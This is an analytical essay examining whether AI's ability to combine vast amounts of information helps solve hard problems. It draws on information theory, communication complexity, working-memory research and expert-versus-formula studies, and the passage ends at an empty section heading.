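# Whether AI can combine far more information than people can, and how much that helps with hard problems

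## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can take in far more text and data than any person can. Many researchers and writers conclude that AI will therefore solve problems that people cannot. They reason that a machine that can consider vast amounts of information together will reach conclusions that no reader, and perhaps no group of readers, could reach.

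A well-known case from medicine illustrates the claim. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow in the cold and cut off the flow of blood. By the mid-1980s, specialists in the disorder had published evidence that their patients' blood was unusually viscous. Other researchers, writing in journals that those specialists had little reason to read, had published evidence that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Together, these findings made fish oil a candidate treatment for Raynaud's. Don Swanson, an information scientist, was the first to publish the connection, in 1986. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, draws the general lesson that new hypotheses may already be implicit in the published literature but go unnoticed because no human can read and integrate all the relevant papers.

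The example is a little awkward for the argument it usually supports, because Swanson was a person working decades before language models existed. The inference was also short enough that anyone with both findings in front of them could make it, and the hard part was bringing the findings together.

### What counts as integration

Information integration means combining several pieces of information to draw a conclusion that none of them supports alone. The two blood findings fit this definition. Neither the papers on Raynaud's nor those on fish oil gave any reason to connect the two topics, so the conclusion depends on information that the findings provide only together (the technical term is synergy).

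People often use the same name for several other abilities. One is access to information. A hospital with ten million patient records has access to them even if nobody has ever concluded anything from them. Another is retrieval, which means finding the records or passages that bear on a question. A librarian who pulls every paper on blood viscosity has done the retrieval, but may not notice that two of the papers belong together. A third is aggregation, which means counting, averaging or summarising many items. A trial that averages the blood pressure of 5,000 patients uses a lot of information, but each patient contributes a little independently, so dropping one hardly changes the result. In the fish-oil case, by contrast, dropping either finding would leave no result.

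Combining information is also different from speed and from reasoning skill. A clerk who checks invoices ten times faster than usual reaches the same conclusions, only sooner. The classical proof that there is no largest prime number requires a clever step but almost no information, so someone could excel at such proofs and still never connect two research literatures.

In practice these abilities are used together. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find out who made an unsigned 1808 sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William. The model proposed a French aristocrat, the viscount de Chabot. According to Inc. Russia, this took 22 minutes, and a key step was finding a footnote in a 2014 dissertation on refugees from the French Revolution, which led to little-known archival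 papers. Humphries then requested the papers and found a diary entry in which Chabot describes drawing a fort that appears in the sketchbook.

Finding the footnote was an impressive feat of retrieval. The identification also took some integration, because the diary is evidence about the sketchbook only when the two are compared. IO+ reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 arrived at the same name without finding the diary. Its answer must have rested on other clues, presumably the fit between the route, the date and what other sources record about Chabot. So the two abilities can operate separately even within one task. Neither news report indicates how often such attempts fail.

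### Where the claim comes from

The oldest version of the claim still in circulation is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows, for one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and the future would be as plain as the past. The intelligence must have all the data and, separately, be able to analyse all of it together.

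Laplace described such an intelligence to explain probability as a measure of human ignorance, not to forecast that one would exist. He wrote that the human mind, for all its success in astronomy, would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Other people made the forecast later. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, name Laplace's picture as one reason people assume that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. They reject this assumption because in some systems tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails.

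Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, comes much closer to the modern claim. A digital mind, in his usage, is any mind that runs on a computer, whether someone copied it from a human brain or built it from scratch. Sotala starts from a difficulty with fast hardware. Computers were gaining power mainly by adding processors side by side, and extra processors shorten a task only so far as the task can be split up. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided among *n* processors, the task runs

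1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

times as fast as on one processor. With 90 per cent of the work divisible, a thousand processors give a speed-up of just under ten.

When extra parallel computing power can't help a machine solve a problem much faster, it can often let the machine take on a larger problem or treat the same one in finer detail. Sotala reasons that because the brain is also massively parallel, more parallel power could give a digital mind "something like a greater working memory equivalent". Working memory is the few items a person can hold in mind and relate to one another at once. With more of it, a mind could pursue more trains of thought at the same time and consider more things in each decision.

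That is nearly the present claim about integration, and the support for it is thin. Sotala points to correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. But a bigger brain might help in many ways unrelated to how many considerations fit into one decision. He concludes that it is an open question how far digital minds could realise any of these advantages.

The best-known statement of the claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the passage in full. Bostrom calls it "clear" that better hardware will make larger working memories possible for digital minds than the four or five chunks that people manage. He is less certain about the assertion that matters for solving hard problems, saying only that larger working memories "might" enable such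 minds to intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can handle only through plodding calculation.

Bostrom also warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. A chip can provide access to billions of items without relating any two of them. The human limit is on how many items a person can actively relate to each other, and relating a thousand items isn't necessarily easy just because storing them is. The same applies to another advantage on Bostrom's list, a population of a billion copies of one program that periodically pool their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Every copy would have access to an enormous amount of information but would still have to relate the items to each other.

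Popular accounts rarely separate the ability to combine information from AI's other advantages. The introductory article by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, lists size, speed, easy copying and several other advantages, then describes their combined result as millions of "supergeniuses" who share information instantly. This description includes combining information, but the article gives no separate argument for that ability.

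Writers on AI in science are more specific, and they make two different claims. The first is that the literature is too large, and too divided among disciplines, for anyone to read the relevant parts. King says this, and so does *AI Urban Scientist* (2025), which lists reasoning across traditionally siloed disciplines among the defining advantages of an AI scientist. The second claim is about how much a person can hold in mind at once. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that nature may contain stable, useful regularities that are "too complex for a human to hold in their mind." He offers language as a precedent, since engineers have built machines that use it well even though no one has written down simple laws for how it works.

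The fish oil and Raynaud's case is purely one of breadth, since anyone can hold its two findings in working memory. No number of such cases would show that solving some problems requires holding hundreds of facts together. Smith has problems of that kind in mind, and the passages in Sotala and Bostrom are about them too.

### How a language model takes in information

Sotala and Bostrom wrote about hypothetical minds, but most of the systems that researchers now test are language models, programs that read and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model, and they store what it has learned. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize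 in Physics, said in a conversation with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that the largest models store what they learn from trillions of examples in about a trillion connections, whereas a person lives for only about two billion seconds. To answer a question, the trained model uses its weights and its context window, which is the text it can read at once, measured in tokens. The window has to hold the question, any documents the user supplies and whatever the model has written so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a mechanism called attention helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of the text. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, which lets them break a problem into smaller steps. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools such as search and code, so it can fetch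 material that was in neither its weights nor its window.

A model can therefore get a fact from any of three places. The findings about fish oil and Raynaud's might both be in its weights from training, a user might paste both papers into the context window, or an agent might have to search a database for them. Success in one of these situations is weak evidence about the others because the obstacles differ. For example, an agent can fail by searching for the wrong thing, which can't happen when both papers are already in the context window.

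### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some hard problems turn on facts that are useful only together.
2. People, alone or in groups, cannot bring enough of these facts together.
3. AI systems can, or will be able to.
4. Bringing the facts together solves the problems, and neither the cost of searching, nor unpredictability, nor missing data prevents it.
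5. The advantage remains when the comparison is with people who have tools and organisations.

These premises imply that AI will solve hard problems that people cannot, provided that all five are true of the same problems. That condition is easy to overlook. Weather forecasting involves huge numbers of measurements that are useful in combination, and computers combine them daily, which no person could do unaided. Yet Heninger and Johnson note that for forecasts more than about ten days ahead, the simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Everything up to premise 4 is true of the weather, but a machine that could take in even more information would gain only a little.

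The word "some" makes premise 1 nearly impossible to deny, since a single case like fish oil is enough, but it also makes the conclusion modest. For AI to transform science by this route, such problems must be common or include the important ones. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a reason to doubt this. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced separate laws of electricity and magnetism with four equations, which implied radio waves that nobody had yet detected. The essay argues that a system trained on the measurements of the day might have predicted those measurements perfectly and never found radio. On this view, the discovery required a new concept, which more facts would not have supplied. But the example also gives some support to the claim, because Maxwell was combining results that other people had found separately.

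The claim that people "cannot" bring the facts together is a strong one, given that Swanson did. A defender can fairly reply that he found one connection and that thousands more may remain to be found, but this changes the claim from what people can do to how much they get done. More readers or better indexes would help if the obstacle is only volume, but they might not if it is how much one mind can relate at a time.

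How much the models have read does not settle premise 3. Hinton, quoted by Claremont McKenna College, observes that identical digital copies can study different datasets and share what they learn, which is why a chatbot can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". Even if this is right, it shows only that a model has access to the information, not that it connects what it has learned. Experiments can test whether it does. "Or will be able to" is a forecast, for which tests of today's models give only indirect evidence.

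The claim depends especially heavily on premise 4. A million papers form about 500 billion possible pairs, nearly all of them meaningless, so a system that proposes connections has to pick out the few worth pursuing, and someone then has to check them. Joining the two blood findings produced a hypothesis about Raynaud's patients, but only giving patients fish oil could show whether it was true. Smith, who is optimistic about AI in science, concedes that where data is sparse, AI and humans alike will struggle to get beyond conjectures and ideas for collecting more data.

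The comparison in premise 5 has been disputed since before language models existed. Sotala reports an argument by James Bach that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to the power organisations have without creating a new kind of power. Sotala agrees that an organisation can gain parallel power by adding people, but he replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, that interest groups within them can hijack their goals, and that their members cannot share memories or skills as copies of a program might. These are reasons to expect a machine to have an advantage over a large research institute, but Sotala does not measure how large the advantage would be. Research institutes can also use AI themselves, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) finds that AI systems currently appear most effective as tools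 inside research programmes that human scientists design and direct. An institute that uses AI this way has both its own staff and the AI's ability to integrate information, so an AI working alone would have to outperform the two combined.

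## When facts must be considered together

Premise 1 is the claim that some hard problems depend on facts that are useful only together. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information in bits, gives this claim an exact meaning. One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Suppose a drug works if a patient has exactly one of two conditions, A and B, and fails if the patient has both or neither. Logicians call this kind of rule exclusive-or. Half of all patients have A, half have B, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. If a doctor learns only that a patient has A, the drug still has a 50% chance of working, because the outcome depends on whether the patient also has B. The same is true if the doctor learns only about B. Each fact alone provides 0 bits of information about the outcome, while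 the two together provide 1 bit, which is enough to determine it.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, used exclusive-or to illustrate synergy. They divide the information that two sources provide about an answer into a part unique to each source, a redundant part that either source could supply, and a synergistic part that only the combination supplies. If *S* is the answer, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sources, and *I* stands for the number of bits provided, then

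*I*(*S*; *R*₁, *R*₂) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

*I*(*S*; *R*₁) = unique₁ + redundant

*I*(*S*; *R*₂) = unique₂ + redundant

In the drug example, the last two totals are zero. No part can be negative, so the unique and redundant parts must also be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. If the two sources were copies of one laboratory report that answered the question, the whole bit would be redundant.

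Many cases mix unique, shared and synergistic information. Another of Williams and Beer's examples is like diagnosing a disease with three equally likely types, where one test detects only type 1 and another detects only type 2. By their measure, each test provides a third of a bit of unique information, the tests share 0.58 bits, and another third of a bit is synergy. There is synergy because it takes negative results on both tests to establish type 3.

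The 0.58 bits are open to dispute. A negative result on the first test rules out type 1 and a negative result on the second rules out type 2, so it is odd to say the tests provide the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a replacement. Later work suggests that no replacement will have every property people want. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three natural requirements, including that no part be negative, cannot all hold. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that with three or more sources, two systems can match in every part of the decomposition but differ in total information.

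This doesn't affect the drug example, where the arithmetic leaves only one possible answer, but it does limit how much premise 1 can support. Facts that are useful only together clearly can exist. However, there is no agreed way to measure how much of the information in a research problem with dozens of relevant facts is synergistic, so the theory can't be used to determine whether problems that depend on such facts are common.

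The drug example is also an unusually clean exclusive-or, in which knowing about A alone does not help predict who will respond. If only 30 per cent of patients have B, then 70 per cent of those with A will respond to the drug, and a doctor who knows only about A can predict correctly 70 per cent of the time. Condition A alone then provides about 0.12 bits of information. A researcher who studies one factor at a time could find this weak clue and then look for whatever explains the exceptions.

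### What a fact is worth to a decision

Bits measure uncertainty, but people usually want information to help them decide something. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the value of information as the expected benefit of seeing it before choosing. In the original drug example, a doctor who must predict whether the drug will work is right 50 per cent of the time with no facts, 50 per cent with either fact, and 100 per cent with both. Whichever fact the doctor learns first adds nothing, and the other then adds 50 percentage points. A hospital that tried tests one at a time and dropped any that didn't improve predictions would drop both.

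Is it ever better not to look? The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that for an ideal reasoner, free information never lowers expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be what act *j* contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation has result *k*. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, while someone who doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. The theorem is the inequality

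Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*)

The inequality holds because a person who looks can always ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, which is why learning about A alone gains the doctor nothing.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The reasoner must revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act, and it must know that it will do both. The observation must also leave the world unchanged. This last condition fails in an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms describes, where Costello checks that a precious match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

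Good extended the result to evidence that a reasoner already holds. He treated consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making "provided that the cost is negligible", as Torsell quotes him. That condition is demanding for a system with millions of papers in storage, and the theorem gives no reason to think that consulting all of them would meet it.

Whether two sources of information raise or lower each other's value also depends on what the reasoner already believes. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, analyze a choice among three actions, which could be a treatment for each of two diseases and a safe default. One test partly identifies the first disease and another partly identifies the second. They compare two situations with the same tests and rewards but different initial beliefs. When the safe default looks clearly best, the first test is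 worth nothing alone, but seeing its result raises the value of the second by a quarter. When the two diseases look equally likely and the default looks poor, each test alone is worth 2.5 units, but the second is worth only about 0.09 once the first result is known.

Shah and colleagues prove that one source can reduce the value of another only if the first source's result might change the decision. In all other cases, they write, "information cooperates". That phrase slightly overstates the result, since the theorem guarantees only that the first source won't reduce the second's value, and it may not increase it. They also connect their result to earlier work on learning traps, in which a community stops consulting a source too early because the source has little value given the community's current beliefs.

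### How more data can hurt a limited reasoner

An ideal reasoner can work out what all its evidence jointly implies, but for real reasoners this can take an enormous amount of computation. A belief network represents a problem as a set of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with links showing which ones directly affect which. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems for which no one has found any. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* states that the worst-case time for exact inference grows exponentially with the size of the network.

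This difficulty applies to machines as much as to people. If every extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. Some kinds of network are much easier, such as a chain in which each variable directly affects only the next. Approximation also helps in many practical cases, but *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* notes that approximate inference is hard in general too, and concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

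One tempting simplification is to treat sources as independent when they aren't. Suppose *n* sources each estimate some quantity, every estimate has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ because the sources share data, methods or assumptions. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

More sources shrink the second term but do not change the first. The table uses ρ = 0.3. Its last two columns compare the typical error of the average with the error a reasoner would expect if they wrongly assumed independence.

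| Sources | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent sources | Actual typical error | Error expected if independent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.0 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.37σ² | 2.7 | 0.61σ | 0.32σ |
| 1,000 | 0.30σ² | 3.3 | 0.55σ | 0.03σ |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the same point more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showing that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Going from ten sources to a thousand reduces the actual error by about a tenth. The careless reasoner thinks its error has fallen to a tenth of what it was, so it now believes its answer is about 17 times more precise than it is. It might then skip an easy check or risk far too much on the estimate. This doesn't violate Good's theorem, because a reasoner that misjudges how its sources are related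 has not revised its beliefs correctly.

The formula describes aggregation, but a different kind of fact can bring the variance below its limit. For example, the estimates could be temperature readings from thermometers with the same factory fault. Dipping one thermometer in ice water provides no information about any patient's temperature. But if the test reveals the shared error exactly, the average of ten corrected readings has a variance of only 0.07σ², less than a quarter of the variance of the average of a thousand uncorrected readings. Using the ice-water result is information integration because that one extra fact is valuable only in combination with the readings.

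### When different minds hold the facts

One mind with all the facts seems to have an obvious advantage over several minds with a few each. *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) founded communication complexity, a field that can measure this advantage. Two parties each hold part of the data, and the problem is to find the fewest bits they must exchange to compute an answer that depends on both parts.

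Facts that are completely useless apart can sometimes be combined with very little communication. One of Yao's examples is a form of exclusive-or. If two parties each hold a whole number and want to know whether the sum is odd, one of them needs to send only a single bit, indicating whether their own number is odd. Likewise, if one doctor knows about condition A and another about B, a one-word message is enough to predict how the drug will work.

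Other tasks require more communication. Suppose two hospitals each hold a file of a million bits and want to know whether the files are identical. Yao proved that a method that never errs and uses no randomness can do essentially no better than sending the whole file. Razborov, in *Communication Complexity*, describes a method that sends far fewer bits, which he attributes to Rabin and Yao, for hospitals that will accept a tiny chance of error. Each hospital treats its bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, and they agree on a prime number between 3 million and 6 million. One hospital picks a random number below the prime, evaluates its polynomial there, divides the result by the prime, and sends the random number and the remainder. The other hospital does the same calculation with its own file and compares the remainders.

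Identical files always give a match. If the files differ, their polynomials can agree at fewer than a million of the 3 million or more possible points, so the chance of a false match is at most one in three. Each round takes fewer than 50 bits. Twenty rounds take fewer than 1,000 bits and reduce the chance of a false match to less than one in three billion.

No such trick works for set disjointness, where each party holds a list drawn from *n* possible items and they want to know whether any item is on both lists. Razborov notes that the required communication is still proportional to *n* even if the parties use randomness and accept a substantial error rate. Informally, a short summary of a long list is likely to leave out the item that the two lists share.

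The fish-oil discovery has this form. One group of researchers had, in effect, a list of things that fish oil changes in the blood, another had a list of things that are abnormal in Raynaud's patients, and someone had to find out whether the lists shared an item. This takes little communication, so the example supports putting everything in one mind less strongly than it seems to. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a method by Håstad and Wigderson for comparing lists of at most *k* items, in which the amount of communication is proportional to *k* however many items exist in the world. Both parties start with the same long sequence of random sets. One party sends the position of the first set that contains its entire list, and the other deletes any of its own items that fall outside that set. Then they swap roles. Lists with nothing in common quickly shrink towards nothing,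 so if the lists fail to shrink, there is very probably a shared item.

*The Round Complexity of Small Set Intersection* (2013) reports a later result that the minimum communication needed is about 2.9 bits per item for long lists. Two lists of 10,000 findings would then need about 29,000 bits, or a page or two of plain text. The fish-oil and Raynaud's researchers could easily have exchanged that much, but they had no reason to compare lists. The theory assumes that both parties know which question they are trying to answer and describe their items in the same way. A single reader of both literatures is more likely to notice that there is a question to ask, and this advantage grows with the number of fields, since any two of them might be connected.

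A group can also fail when its members exchange conclusions instead of facts. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) starts from a theorem by Scott Aaronson. Two ideal reasoners who take turns reporting rough versions of their current estimates will approximately agree after exchanging a number of bits that depends only on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, however much each of them knows.

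However, they may agree on a bad answer. The doctor who knows about A thinks the drug has a 50 per cent chance of working, and so does the doctor who knows about B. They agree before either has spoken, so neither sees a reason to discuss it, although A and B together would settle the question. Groups of people can fail in much the same way. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the parties' information has diminishing returns, so that each party's facts are worth less to someone who already knows the other's. Economists who have read mostly the same reports can therefore just swap forecasts, but the two doctors have to tell each other what they found.

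A single mind that considers both conditions avoids this problem, and so does a team whose members share their evidence. Communication can also slow a single machine, because its parts must send each other data. Paturi and Simon (1984) list communication as the bottleneck in many parallel algorithms and chip designs. But a machine can move a bit between its parts much faster than a person can read or say one.

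### Where joint information should matter

Combining information should matter most when the meaning of one fact depends on another. The purest case is a form of encryption called the one-time pad. The sender combines a message with a random key by exclusive-or, and anyone with only the key or only the encrypted text learns nothing about the contents. Science and business have many less extreme cases. Two drugs that are safe separately may be dangerous together. An invoice for 500 machines looks normal until an auditor compares it with a warehouse record showing that 300 arrived. A software fault may appear only when two components that passed their own tests run at the same time. In all of these cases, someone who studies each item carefully but separately can miss the answer.

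AI's ability to combine far more information than people can should matter little when the sources mostly repeat each other or each adds a small amount independently. Opinion polls are one example, and averaging the forecasts of experts who follow the same news is another. More sources do help, up to the limit set by their shared errors, but anyone with a decent sample and a calculator can get most of the benefit.

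Combining more information should make no difference for some questions. A single reliable test settles a patient's blood group, and no number of past spins helps predict the next number on a fair roulette wheel.

Very different kinds of problems can arise in the same field, and even from the same hospital records. Averaging thousands of blood-pressure readings is just aggregation. Finding out why a drug raises blood pressure only in patients who also take a second one might require just a few dozen records, but someone has to look at both prescriptions together.

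## How much people can combine, alone and in groups

Premise 2 is the claim that people, alone or in groups, cannot bring enough facts together. For individuals, the obvious candidate for such a limit is working memory. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that Miller offered seven as a rough estimate and that the real limit averages about four.

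The lower figure comes from experiments that stop people from using tricks. Someone who hears a list can silently rehearse part of it, so experimenters make participants repeat a single word throughout. People can also group items into chunks, sets of items linked so strongly that they take up only one place in memory. Cowan's example is FBICBSIBMIRS, which has twelve letters, but anyone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan compared lists of single words with lists of word pairs that people had already learned. With rehearsal blocked, people recalled about three chunks whether a chunk was one word or two.

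Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory can hold, and part of the disagreement is over what to count. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare Cowan's limit of four with a rival model's limit of seven. The difference hardly matters here, since Bostrom and Smith have in mind problems that involve far more than seven facts.

People's ability to relate the items they hold in mind matters more. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word belonged where. On this evidence, people lose the links between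 items before they lose the items themselves, which makes it hard to combine many facts in their heads.

### Relating five variables at once

*Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed measuring mental capacity by how many variables a person can relate, instead of by how many items they can store. Halford said in a University of Queensland statement (1998) that an overloaded operator typically has all the knowledge and skill the job needs, but gets into difficulty because a single decision requires integrating too much information.

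In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this with statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. Suppose people rate fresh carrot cake 4 points above frozen carrot cake, but fresh chocolate cake only 2 points above frozen. The preference for freshness then depends on the flavour, which is a two-way interaction. If that dependence is stronger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way.

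The participants in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. They looked at bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had to choose the wording that correctly described each graph. To isolate the effect of complexity, the researchers compared one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions with about the same number of bars and amount of text. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." On five-way problems, people did no better than chance.

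This is the most direct evidence for premise 2, because none of the variables could be left out. But it covers only 30 people doing one kind of task, and some of the difficulty may come from following a sentence about differences between differences between differences. How the data are displayed could also matter. *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension* (2012) notes that people interpret bar graphs and line graphs of such data differently, even with only two variables.

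Experts may get around the limit by chunking. Cowan cites work by Gobet and Simon in which expert chess players held much larger chunks than other players, but no more of them. A strong player sees a familiar arrangement of many pieces as one thing. Chunks built up over years seem to have no maximum size.

Cowan argues that a person can form a new chunk only while holding all its parts in mind together, so a new chunk can join only about four items at first. It can then grow a little at a time, which works well when every stage is worth remembering, as in a common chess opening. But suppose a drug works only in patients who have an odd number of five conditions, and half of all patients have each condition, independently of the others. Knowing which of any four conditions a patient has doesn't help predict whether the drug will work. A doctor therefore has no reason to remember a group of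 two, three or four of them, and gradual chunking never starts. Chunking helps people with combinations they already know, and with new ones whose parts look promising on their own.

Writing things down reduces how much people have to hold in mind at once. A five-way interaction among variables with two settings each involves 32 averages. Anyone can write them down in pairs, subtract to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, none of which requires holding more than two numbers in mind. Cowan also mentions an experiment in which people trained to store some of the digits on their fingers could recall more of them.

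Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five dimensions and many more. They can't picture such a space, but they can write down its rules and apply them one at a time. So Halford overstated his results when he told the University of Queensland that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". His experiment does show that people are unlikely to see a five-way relationship just by looking. To find it on paper, they need some reason to do those particular 31 subtractions.

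### Experts against simple formulas

Many real decisions require a judgement from several clues, and there is much more evidence about these. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals with statistical formulas at predicting, for example, how well students would do. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the professionals in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as well in most of the others.

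Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". His clearest example is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had essentially no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

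The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because they rated severity while the formula was built to fit survival times. But a good severity rating should presumably have at least some relation to survival, and other studies in Dawes's paper show the same pattern when people and formulas predicted the same outcome.

To find out how good a formula has to be, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared judges with three sorts of formula on five sets of predictions. All three add up the same clues after putting them on a common scale. The first copies the weight that each judge seemed to give each clue. The second uses random weights but fixes their direction, so that a higher test score always counts in a student's favour. The third gives every clue equal weight. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

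| What was predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
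| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The formula that copies the judges beats them every time, even though it knows nothing they don't. Its advantage is consistency. A person who gives test scores a lot of weight for one applicant may give them less for the next, perhaps because of something irrelevant in the file, while the formula treats every applicant alike. Random weights do about as well as the copied ones or better, so the judges' sense of which clues mattered most was worth very little once the direction of each clue was known. (The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is shaky, since Dawes could compare its ratings with later outcomes for only 23 students.)

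These studies support premise 2 less than they seem to, because most of what Dawes calls integration is aggregation. In his formulas, each clue contributes its own amount whatever the other clues are. He says the formulas work best when a higher value on each clue points the same way regardless of the rest. That isn't true in the drug example, where condition A is a good sign for a patient without condition B and a bad sign for a patient with it. The studies therefore establish that experts are bad at adding up many small considerations, which a pocket calculator can do.

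The ellipse experiment is more of a problem for premise 1 than for premise 2, because it shows that adding features can give nearly the right answer even when they interact. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, so the effect of size depended on the other two features. Adding the features with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because a higher score on any feature tended to raise the value.

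People are also better than formulas at taking account of rare but decisive facts. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg will rightly ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be included in it, but anyone can see that this one will probably keep him at home. Dawes found no studies in which experts did better than formulas when both used the same codable information, which leaves room for cases like this.

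### How much one person can read

People can only combine facts they have come across. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) analysed 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 5,000-word paper takes 21 minutes, so someone who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could finish about 5,700 such papers a year.

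This is generous, because scientific papers contain equations and unfamiliar terms, and nobody reads at full speed for eight hours. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, so even someone reading at 300 would get through only about 7,200.

The US National Science Board's *Publications Output* (2023) counted about 3.3 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2022. Someone reading full-time for a year would cover less than 0.2 per cent of them.

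Nobody needs to read everything. Most papers have no bearing on any given question, and a researcher can skim abstracts or search for key terms. Semafor quotes the chief executive of Autoscience, a startup with a commercial interest in automated research, as saying that reading ten papers a week is very hard, whereas AI systems can read 17,000 and work out which are relevant. Picking out relevant papers is retrieval, which would be very useful for a researcher with a definite question, but someone has to think of the question first.

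About 580 full-time readers could also read the whole year's output between them, which is fewer people than many universities employ. But if they divided the papers at random, the chance that the same person would read both papers needed to make a given connection would be about 1 in 580. Dividing them by subject raises that chance for two papers on the same disease, but makes it much lower for a connection like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's, because the two papers would go to different people. The readers would then have to find the connection by talking to each other.

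### What groups fail to mention

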